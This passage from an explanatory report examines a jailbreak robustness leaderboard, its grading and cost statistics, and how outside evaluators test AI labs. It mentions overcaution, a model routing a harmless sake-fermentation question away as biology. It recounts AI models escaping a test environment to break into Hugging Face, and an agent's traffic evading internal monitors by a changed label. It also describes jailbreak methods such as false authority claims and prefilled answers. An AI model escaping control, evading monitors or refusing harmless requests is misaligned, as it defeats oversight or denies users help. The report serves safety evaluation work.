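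Section 7 described a jailbreak study in which many of the "forbidden" requests were harmless. To guard against this, Timm and colleagues sent each of their own requests ten times without a jailbreak. Claude Fable 5 answered none of the 360 attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered one each, and Grok 4.5 answered 15. When asked, the models also labelled nearly all the requests as harmful.

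Three automated graders, all using GPT-5.4 mini, scored every answer from 0 to 1. An answer counted as a success if it scored at least 0.75 each for complying and staying on the subject, and at least 0.5 for covering a list of harmful details prepared for that request. The lists came from the jailbroken DeepSeek model's answers, so the coverage score measures how detailed an answer is but not whether it is correct.

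A variant counted as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75% of a domain's 72 requests. Testing all 1,500 variants with every request on all four models would have taken about 2.2 million attempts, so FAR.AI screened them in stages. It ran a variant on the full set only if the variant first succeeded on at least four of eight requests in a domain and then on at least half of another 24. The screening probably missed few universal jailbreaks, because a variant that works on exactly 75% of requests has about a 97% chance of passing the first stage.

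Grading errors probably excluded more jailbreaks. FAR.AI staff labelled 600 answers by hand and found that the graders had wrongly marked 2.3% of the failures as successes and missed 23.6% of the real successes. If the graders miss the same share of successes for the strongest attacks, a jailbreak that works on all 72 requests would score about 76% on average, and about a third of such jailbreaks would fall below the threshold by chance. The counts for the weaker models are therefore likely to be too low, as Timm and colleagues acknowledge.

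A count of zero could also mean that the graders missed successful jailbreaks. The hand-labelled sample included 200 random answers from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, which were rarely jailbroken in early runs, and none was a real success. This is some evidence that the graders rarely miss successes, but FAR.AI did not repeat the check on the newer Claude and GPT models in the ranking.

### The same parts, chosen by a person

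The table gives the number of variants that were universal in at least one domain.

| Model | Random variants (of 1,000) | Expert variants (of 500) | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

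Timm and colleagues describe the expert's advantage as roughly tenfold, but the expert's set had half as many variants, so the advantage looks larger per variant. On Grok, 77% of the expert's variants were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6.3% of the random ones, or about 12 times as many. On Gemini the figures were 46% and 1.8%, or about 26 times as many. The techniques, requests, graders and models were the same, so the difference comes from who chose the combinations. A designer who published only the random result for Gemini could truthfully say that more than 98% of the variants had failed as universal jailbreaks.

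However, the red-teamer found largely the same weak spots as the random attacks. Across the ten model-domain pairs for Grok and Gemini, average success rates under random and expert attacks had a rank correlation of 0.93. A random sample therefore showed fairly well where these two models were weak, but it was a poor guide to how weak they were.

Biology was the exception to the bad results, since the random search found no universal jailbreak there for any of the four models. Filters outside the model seem to explain part of this. Without a jailbreak, Google's service blocked at least 97% of the biology requests before Gemini produced an answer, but none of the cyber requests. Anthropic's service blocked every request in all five domains. Outer filters can't fully explain resistance to jailbreaks, though, because GPT-5.6 Sol was also resistant in chemistry, where OpenAI's service blocked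 hardly any requests in advance.

In *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, the notes to a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview, Gleave explains that developers began with biology because their voluntary commitments focused on it, and that a safeguard takes about a year of work before it is ready for use. Two versions of Grok show the effect of this focus. Ten of the expert's variants were universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none were on Grok 4.5, but the newer model did the same or worse in the other four domains. A developer who tested only biology would have reported a clear improvement.

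### What no successes in 1,000 draws proves

Suppose a share p of the pool consists of universal jailbreaks for some model. The chance that 1,000 random draws include none of them is

(1 − p)^1000.

For p = 1% this is about 0.004%, so a tester who finds nothing can rule out 1% with great confidence. For p = 0.1% it is 37%, and finding nothing would be unremarkable. Applying the same 5% cut-off as in Section 9 means setting (1 − p)^1000 = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 0.3%. (Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the limit is close to 3 divided by the number of draws.)

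So with 95% confidence, fewer than 0.3% of the variants in the pool are universal jailbreaks for Claude Fable 5 in any given domain, and the same bound holds for GPT-5.6 Sol. But the pool has 100 million variants, so nearly 300,000 of them could still be universal jailbreaks for either model in a given domain.

The expert's 500 failed attempts suggest that the true share is below the 0.3% limit. If the expert's choices worked 12 times as often as random ones, as they did on Grok, about 18 of the 500 would have succeeded against a model at that limit. This argument is weaker than the statistical one because it assumes that the techniques that work better on Grok also work better on Claude. Anthropic and OpenAI may have blocked the techniques that experts favour, leaving obscure combinations that would only be tried in a random draw.

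Both arguments apply only to the pool, so a core strategy outside the 23 could work every time without contradicting any of these figures.

### From a rate to a price

To turn rates into dollars, Timm and colleagues imagine an attacker who has FAR.AI's tools and tries variants in random order. The attacker tests each one on 8 requests and drops it if fewer than half succeed. Survivors go through a full test of 103 requests. That number gives an 80% chance of confirming a jailbreak that works 85% of the time, with only a 5% chance of accepting one that works just 75% of the time. The expected cost is

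cost = c × [8 + s × (103 − 8)] × n × r,

where c is the price of one attempt, s the share of variants that pass the first screen, n the average number of variants the attacker must try, and r a correction for near-duplicates. The correction is there because ten rewordings of one idea are easier to miss than ten separate ideas.

Suppose each attempt costs 10 cents, 5% of variants pass the screen, and one variant in 50 is universal. Each variant needs 12.75 attempts on average, which costs about $1.28. Testing 50 variants costs $64, or $128 if duplicates double the search.

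By this method, a universal jailbreak costs between $102 and $206 for Grok 4.5, depending on the domain, and between $307 and $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, excluding biology. The better-known figures, $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini, come from a simpler calculation that divides the amount FAR.AI spent on a model by the number of jailbreaks it found. The two methods can give very different results. For cyberattacks on Grok, FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, gives $24, while the attacker model gives $206.

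The attacker's procedure affects the cost even more. Without the first screen, the median cost across domains rises from $393 to about $3,300 for Gemini and from $164 to $925 for Grok. Timm and colleagues varied several such settings and the order of the models never changed, so the ranking depends much less on these settings than the costs do.

The figure of over $14,000 deserves the most caution. The formula would divide by zero when a search finds no successes, so Timm and colleagues substituted the rule-of-three limit, which treats the 1,000 draws as if they had contained three successes. They say they are 95% confident that an attacker would have to spend at least this much, but the limit applies to the average cost. If the true share were exactly 0.3%, an attacker would need about 330 variants on average, but half of attackers would succeed within about 230, and a few would succeed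 on the first try.

The $14,200 limit is also odd. It is the same for every model and domain without a success, although the models' prices differ, and it is the same whether or not the attacker screens. By the formula, screening should lower it about thirteenfold, because an attacker facing a well-defended model would drop nearly every variant after 8 requests instead of 103. If $14,200 is right for an attacker who doesn't screen, the limit for one who does would be about $1,100. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol would still be well ahead, but the data would not establish the hundredfold gap that FAR.AI announced.

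These prices exclude the labour of building the tools and the trouble of opening new accounts after a ban. FAR.AI says they show how hard an attack is to find, not what anyone would pay for one.

### A floor made of known attacks

Timm and colleagues left out every attack that adapts to its target. Such attacks work better against strong defences, as the re-tests in Section 6 showed, but each needs its own search against the live model, which would have been too expensive across thousands of combinations. FAR.AI therefore calls the result a floor. It published the list of techniques as part of a Minimal Standard for Safeguards, under which no known or easily discovered version of these attacks should reliably get dangerous help from a model. FAR.AI argues that developers can meet this standard with defences that competitors already use and have described publicly.

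Failing a test built from a fixed list of jailbreak techniques is much more informative than passing it. Gleave says a determined expert can still break the best Anthropic and OpenAI models, though it takes weeks. Researchers at Amazon jailbroke Claude Fable 5 soon after its launch (Section 9).

The list also overlaps with what developers train on. Anthropic trained its classifiers on examples written in the style of known jailbreaks, and most of FAR.AI's techniques are known jailbreaks. Developers quickly block exact copies of famous prompts, so Timm and colleagues rewrote them as new variants of mostly known methods. In this respect the test resembles an image benchmark that uses new mixtures of familiar corruptions, and a perfect score is evidence of robustness to more variants of the same methods.

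Publishing the list makes this worse over time. No developer could train on 100 million variants one by one, but 67 techniques is a manageable number. FAR.AI wants developers to defend against them, and a model that learns to do so is safer from those attacks, but its next score will be weaker evidence of how it handles unfamiliar ones. FAR.AI held some attacks back, and the public report leaves out details of the successful ones, but the companies under test received the full version so that they could fix the weaknesses. Only the attacks that FAR.AI has shown to nobody remain useful for the next round, and holding back whole techniques would be a better check than holding back combinations of published ones.

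The leaderboard also leaves out harmless requests, so a model that refused everything would share first place. Gleave says that when he asked Claude Fable 5 how sake is fermented, the system treated it as a biology question and passed him to an older model. A newer index, introduced in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (December 1, 2026), rewards models for answering harmless requests as well as for refusing harmful ones, including under common jailbreak techniques.

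FAR.AI also has an interest in the outcome, because it suggests that governments could require its standard when they buy AI systems, and a wide gap between developers supports that proposal. This interest is a reason to check the prices carefully, but it hardly explains 231 universal jailbreaks for one model and none for another under the same graders.

### Google's reply and later tests

Rohin Shah, who directs work on AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, told Wired that the results were not a comprehensive assessment of Gemini's safety, because some jailbreaks are more severe than others. FAR.AI would agree that the test isn't comprehensive. A test's incompleteness is a good reason to doubt a pass, but a longer test could only have added to Gemini's 249 failures.

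The point about severity is stronger. Nobody checked the answers for accuracy, so the leaderboard counts a jailbreak that yields detailed but wrong instructions the same as one that yields a working method. Timm and colleagues reply that jailbroken answers from newer models lose little quality, citing the Anthropic study described in Section 7. That study used Claude models, so it is only indirect evidence about Gemini.

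Developers disagree about which jailbreaks are severe. Gleave recalls that when he reported serious universal jailbreaks to one company, it said that fixing them wasn't on its roadmap, while another treated the same kind of result as an emergency. In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, proposed a common scale. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the scale would grade a jailbreak by how much capability it gives the attacker, how widely it works and how easy it is to use. FAR.AI's test provides some evidence about how widely a jailbreak works and how easy it is to use, but it would need experts to mark the answers to measure the capability gained.

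Google and OpenAI have released newer models since July, and other outside groups have tested them with different attacks. Gray Swan reported in November that a single jailbreak attempt for help with chemical weapons had a 5.7% chance of success against Gemini 4 Neon and a 1.4% chance against GPT-6.2 Astra. For biological weapons, the chance against Gemini 4 Neon was 6.2%, so these results don't show the biology advantage that FAR.AI saw in Gemini 3.1 Pro. The two sets of results can't be compared directly, because the models and attacks differ and a success rate per attempt can't be converted into a number of universal jailbreaks.

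A US government test found failures that FAR.AI's method would not have counted. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, ran four covert tests on ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that all four chatbots refused at first and then gave information that the office judged usable for planning an attack. An attacker with one plan only needs help with that plan, so a method can be useful to them without working on three quarters of a list. Four tests can't show how often this happens, but they fit the view that a ranking by universal jailbreaks leaves out some attackers who matter.

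### DeepSeek-V4-Pro and the models left off the list

Two months before the leaderboard, FAR.AI had tested the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Pro through DeepSeek's official service. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) tried three attacks of their own choosing, rather than sampling from a pool, and recorded how long each took to prepare.

| Attack | Success rate | Preparation |
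|---|---|---|
| No attack, direct requests | 0% | – |
| Old public jailbreak | 100% | about 15 minutes |
| False claim of authority | 99.6% | about 45 minutes |
| Writing the start of the model's answer for it | 99.6% | about 150 minutes |

A designer who tested only direct requests would have reported perfect safeguards. The jailbreak that defeated them had been written for an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.2, and shared on social media, and it worked on the new model without changes. The developer could have found and tried this static attack before release. The jailbroken model kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding, and FAR.AI later used it to draft the leaderboard's requests.

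These success rates aren't comparable to Grok's 6.3% or 77%. Each is the share of requests answered under one chosen attack, whereas the leaderboard's percentages are shares of attacks that pass a threshold. One also can't estimate from three expert-chosen attacks how many others would work, though this hardly matters for a model this weak, because an attacker needs only one. Sampling 1,500 variants is worthwhile when models are so hard to break that simple tests no longer distinguish between them.

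The leaderboard doesn't include DeepSeek-V4-Pro or any other open model. FAR.AI is still working out a fair standard for models whose safeguards users can remove. Gleave says that FAR.AI tests every leading open release and has never needed more than a few hours to break one. In the latest result, *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) found that the model complied with 0.3% of direct harmful requests and with up to 99.4% under attack. FAR.AI argues in its announcement that an attacker refused by one model will try others until one complies. By that argument, an attacker's easiest option in July was probably a model that the leaderboard didn't include.

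## What outside evaluators are allowed to test

FAR.AI didn't need permission for its leaderboard because it attacked services that anyone can pay to use. Outsiders need the developer's consent to test a model before release or with its safeguards switched off. The developer can attach conditions to that consent, and these can restrict a test as much as if the developer had chosen the attacks.

Suppose S is the set of everything a real attacker could try, and a contract limits the evaluator to part of that set, S′. By the reasoning in Section 1, R(S′) ≥ R(S), so even an independent evaluator who searches S′ perfectly can overstate the system's robustness.

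### Who gets in, to which version, and for how long

OpenAI invites its outside testers to do three kinds of work, according to *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). They run their own evaluations, review OpenAI's methods, or supply subject experts who try the model and fill in surveys. For GPT-5, the outside evaluations covered long autonomous tasks, deception, planning laboratory work, and hacking.

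Industry guidance also lets developers decide when and how deeply outside assessors test. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), the Forum's members engage assessors "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals". The document even allows a company's own staff to conduct an open-ended assessment if they are independent enough of the teams that built and tested the safeguards.

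A developer can also exclude a tester, as Anthropic did when it withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 from the UK institute before release (Section 9). Readers of system cards may not notice which testers were left out. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reviewed outside testing as of December 2025 and found that some cards mentioned outside evaluators without naming them. The cards often omitted the methods as well.

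By default, OpenAI gives outsiders models that are public or ready for production. It has also given some groups early checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved before it is finished. Apollo Research, a group that tests whether models deceive their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that outsiders have too often seen only the final checkpoint, shortly before release. A test of the finished model would have come too late to prevent the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI models undergoing internal tests escaped their restricted environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

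Outside testing can also stop too early. Brundage and colleagues note that companies frequently update their systems without giving outsiders access to reassess them, so a published result may describe a version that nobody uses any more.

A short visit limits what a clean result can prove. If one evaluator works for three weeks, or about 120 hours, and finds nothing, the formula in Section 9 still can't rule out a rate of one serious weakness per 40 hours of work. Two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that the evaluators needed more information after drafting their report, and that OpenAI agreed to extra visits, which brought the total to six days. Under a stricter contract, they would have had to publish without that information.

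### From the public interface to internal systems

Suppose a chatbot gives no useful answer to any of 100 questions about weapons. It may lack the information to answer, or its safeguards may be blocking the answers, and an evaluator with ordinary public access can't easily tell which. The difference matters because an attacker who later gets past the safeguards could get any answers they were blocking. Evaluators can find out by testing a helpful-only model, a version trained to answer every request.

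OpenAI gave models both with and without safeguards to groups working on biology and hacking. Several other groups could read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, which can reveal that a model is deliberately doing badly on a test. But Brundage and colleagues found that most evaluators had only the access of an ordinary user.

Some weaknesses cannot be found through any public interface. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking part of the system that monitors the company's internal AI agents. The monitors watched only traffic labelled as coming from Claude Code, so changing a single setting that altered the label let the agent's traffic bypass them. Charnock and colleagues report that METR called this flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

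The developer can also choose the topic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI's plans for METR to look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. METR would set its own priorities and design its own experiments, but only within that run. The largest run is a sensible place to look, but the findings won't cover problems that arise in other runs.

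Outside tests have focused on models. Brundage and colleagues found comparatively few tests of safeguards, controls on the wider platform, or how a company makes safety decisions.

### Payment and permission to publish

OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, in money or free use of its models, though some decline. It says no payment depends on the result. That rules out the most direct conflict of interest, but an evaluator may still worry that it won't be invited back after a harsh report. Brundage and colleagues compare this problem to one in financial auditing, where the collapses of Enron and Wirecard showed the danger of auditors earning most of their revenue from a few large clients. Evaluators of leading AI models also have only a handful of possible clients.

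Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. Operational independence is hard to achieve because only the developer can give evaluators access to the system.

OpenAI has published excerpts from the confidentiality agreements its testers sign. One requires testers to get written approval before they publish. The excerpts define confidential information to include the outputs of unreleased models, the tester's own work product, and the terms of the contract. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and accuracy, and it has approved reports by METR, Apollo Research and the security company Irregular.

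Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that it has blocked an unfavourable report, but outsiders would have trouble finding out if it had. Suppose a share b of outside tests find a serious weakness, and a developer approves all the favourable reports but only a share a of the unfavourable ones. The share of published reports that describe a serious weakness is then

ab / (ab + 1 − b).

If 40% of tests find a weakness, and the developer approves half of those reports and all of the others, then only 25% of published reports (0.2/0.8) describe a weakness. The published reports would together give too favourable a picture of the system, even if each one were accurate.

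Some newer agreements replace approval with a right to remove details. Under a November 2026 agreement, OpenAI may ask Apollo Research to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees say in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls this right to explain such limits "meta-transparency".

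METR may publish its conclusions about Anthropic without a company veto, as Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. But Anthropic can require redactions. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the information could speed up other developers. METR could still give its main conclusions and list the kinds of evidence it had to leave out.

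Such a report is much better than none, but readers can't check it. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert who saw it might have reached a different conclusion. Redaction need not be this extensive. In an earlier exercise, METR had access to the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions.

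### Protection for testers without an invitation

A developer's terms of service often forbid the attacks that an uninvited tester needs to try. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes that companies promise not to sue people for good-faith research that follows company disclosure rules (a legal safe harbour) and not to suspend their accounts for it (a technical safe harbour).

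Account suspensions already affect which systems researchers study, and were one reason a team in Section 7 left out commercial models. A safe harbour would help such teams, but criminals would also claim to be acting in good faith, so somebody has to decide who qualifies. If the developer decides, it is again choosing who tests its system. Longpre and colleagues suggested companies could hand that decision to an independent body.

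*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), a second paper by Longpre and colleagues, proposes a standard form for reporting flaws, disclosure programmes that accept more than conventional security bugs, and a shared centre that passes each report to every developer it may affect. The replayed attacks in Section 8 support the last proposal. Those that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 often worked on the other models too, so a report sent only to Anthropic would have left the other developers exposed.

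Developers have adopted parts of this. Anthropic pays outsiders a standing bounty for jailbreaks, but only those that affect its own systems. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues were still asking developers and governments to create safe harbours. They would limit the protection to auditors who follow established good practice, so that it doesn't excuse careless ones.

### Four levels of audit

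The phrase "independently tested" can describe a week spent using a public chatbot or months spent examining internal records. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels so readers can tell how much confidence an audit deserves.

At the lowest level, AAL-1, auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them and mainly judge a particular system. AAL-2 requires auditors to see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements, and assess the company's risks as a whole. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for all leading developers and AAL-2 soon for the most advanced. They consider neither of the top two levels technically or organisationally feasible yet.

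Under the proposal, auditors would also design the tests, defining their own measures and criteria instead of checking the ones the company had picked. They could widen the audit if something unexpected came up. A conclusion would lapse automatically when the assumptions behind it stopped being true, for instance after a major update.

The paper equates AAL-1 with the best practice of late 2025. One of the first examples was METR's review of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models. The paper also recommends a body to audit the auditors, modelled on the one that oversees financial auditors in the United States. Several contributors work for METR or Apollo Research, which would gain work if the paper's proposals were adopted. However, the paper also recommends rules that would constrain them, such as waiting periods before moving between auditing and industry jobs.

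### Evaluators inside the company

Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to work inside AI companies, with the same access as senior alignment researchers or staff who assess risks. An outsider with access to internal records can check whether the company's own tests used weak attacks or skipped part of the system.

In September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, each committed to such an arrangement. The table lists some assessments conducted inside companies before and after those commitments.

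| Evaluator and company | Start | People and time | A main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | March 2026 | 1 person, 3 weeks | Covered only part of the monitoring of internal agents |
| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI | July 2026 | a small team, 6 days | Could not query the model involved |
| METR at Anthropic | October 2026 | 6 people, ongoing | Anthropic can require redactions |
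| Apollo Research at OpenAI | November 2026 | 6 people, 4 months | Access limited to an agreed scope |

The Apollo Research project is one of four that OpenAI agreed to on November 16. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that their access is more restricted than the employee-level access Altman had promised. The interpretability company Goodfire, for example, will write mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

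Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators stay permanently and publish detailed reports at least every quarter. The evaluators would keep editorial control and take serious unresolved concerns to the company's board. A developer that decides each time whether to allow a visit may invite evaluators mainly when it expects good results. A fixed schedule prevents this but gives the company time to prepare, so unannounced visits would be a better test of normal conditions.

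One option in the paper, exit clauses that could let a developer withdraw before the findings come out, would undo much of this. Charnock and colleagues mention these clauses as a way to ease companies' worries about their reputations. If developers used them when the results were bad, the public would again see a favourable selection of results.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes organising evaluations around the developer's safety claims, which evaluators try to confirm or disprove. One claim in its OpenAI pilot is that training didn't reward the model for subverting its developers. Settling the claims in advance makes it harder for a developer to reinterpret a bad result, but evaluators may not look for weaknesses that the claims don't cover.

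Government inspectors already work on site in other industries. The US nuclear regulator stations at least two at every nuclear plant, and federal inspectors must be present while slaughterhouses operate. But METR has no authority over Anthropic that the company can't revoke, as Gyges (2026) points out in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, which answers its title's question with an unqualified no. METR can tell the public about a problem but can't make Anthropic fix it.

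Evaluators also need enough people to make use of their access. During the Hugging Face investigation, METR and Redwood Research had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic acknowledges there that nobody has settled how to fund independent evaluators or what information they should see. Accenture isn't neutral either, because its business includes helping clients deploy AI.

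### What the rules require

Most current rules leave the choice of outside evaluator to the developer.

| Rule | What it asks for | Who chooses the evaluator | Who chooses the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Outside evaluations, with exceptions | Developer | Developer and evaluator, within the Code's standards |
| California's SB 53 | A public account of how the developer uses outside evaluators | Developer | Developer and evaluator |
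| New York's RAISE Act | Similar to California's | Developer | Developer and evaluator |
| Illinois's SB 315 | A yearly independent audit of compliance | Developer | Auditor, within the requirements of the law |
| US voluntary framework | Government access before release | Government | Not public |

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but signing it is one way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must have qualified independent evaluators test models that pose systemic risks. They may skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they searched early and found nobody qualified. The Code also asks them to give some outside researchers free access after release and not to retaliate against good-faith testing, which is close to the safe harbour that Longpre and colleagues proposed. The AI Act itself lets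 the European Commission evaluate a model or appoint experts to do so. This is the clearest exception to developers' control, because the company picks neither the evaluator nor the tests.

California doesn't require outside testing, but its law does require large developers to publish a safety framework that describes how they use third parties, and to report how much outside evaluators were involved in their risk assessments. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that a developer can be fined up to $1 million for breaking its own framework. But Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's frameworks provide for outside evaluations only "as appropriate", and OpenAI's only when they are "available and feasible". A developer that decides outside testing isn't appropriate therefore probably hasn't broken its framework.

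Stelling and colleagues found the same kind of wording throughout the twelve frameworks they scored. The median score was 18% of what they would expect from practice in other high-risk industries.

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, broadly follows California's approach. Illinois goes further by requiring large developers to hire a third party for an independent audit every year. But the audit covers compliance with the law's requirements, chiefly that the developer has a framework and follows it, which an auditor could confirm without trying any new attacks.

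The federal government relies on voluntary arrangements. A June 2026 executive order called for a framework giving the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, so outsiders can't tell how the government selects its tests. Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence also pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. The pledge's wording is loose enough that OpenAI presented its four November agreements as fulfilling it, even though OpenAI chose the evaluators and agreed on the scope with each.

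### Why developers want to keep some control

Developers know their systems best, and outsiders with little access can miss weaknesses that an employee would find. The Frontier Model Forum argues on these grounds that outside assessments should add to internal testing, not replace it. Two examples from earlier sections give this view some support. Anthropic's own browser test found more successful attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 than a public contest did, and outsiders who rebuilt WocaR-RL, a defence for reinforcement learning agents, left out a part that made it work.

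Some tests also need equipment that few outsiders have. Before releasing the open model gpt-oss, OpenAI trained a version of it to be as dangerous as possible, to see what a malicious user could achieve. It asked outside experts to review this work rather than repeat it. OpenAI changed its final procedure in response to some of their suggestions and published its reasons for rejecting the others. But reviewers are more likely to improve the developer's attacks than to find new ones.

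Developers' knowledge of their own systems justifies keeping internal tests, but it is a poor reason to restrict outside ones. METR found the flaw in Anthropic's monitoring because the company gave it access. If outside evaluators miss things because they lack access, a developer can give them more.

Security is a stronger reason for limits. Working jailbreaks, details of safeguards and access to unprotected models would be useful to criminals, and attackers also target evaluators. METR (2026) disclosed that in March 2026 attackers stole a key it used to run public models, and that in May others tried and failed to reach its internal data. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information. Developers can reduce the danger by having evaluators work on company computers in company offices and checking what they take away. These measures restrict where the information goes but leave evaluators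 free to choose their tests.

The legal risk to developers is harder to remove. Charnock and colleagues cite a US court order that made the bank Capital One hand over a consultant's report on a security breach. If only careful companies invite evaluators, those companies may face lawsuits that less careful competitors avoid. Requiring every developer to accept evaluators would remove that disadvantage.

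Evaluators have ties and blind spots of their own. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that METR couldn't meet the legal standard of independence for financial auditors. METR has since publicly disagreed with Anthropic on an important point. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low but said that the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Social ties didn't prevent that criticism, though they could still affect which questions METR thinks to ask.

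Qualified evaluators are scarce, so the same few groups test several developers. If those groups share methods, they may all miss the same weakness, just as several similar attacks on an image classifier can fail for the same reason. OpenAI's November agreements reduce this risk by giving four groups different specialities, although OpenAI selected all four.
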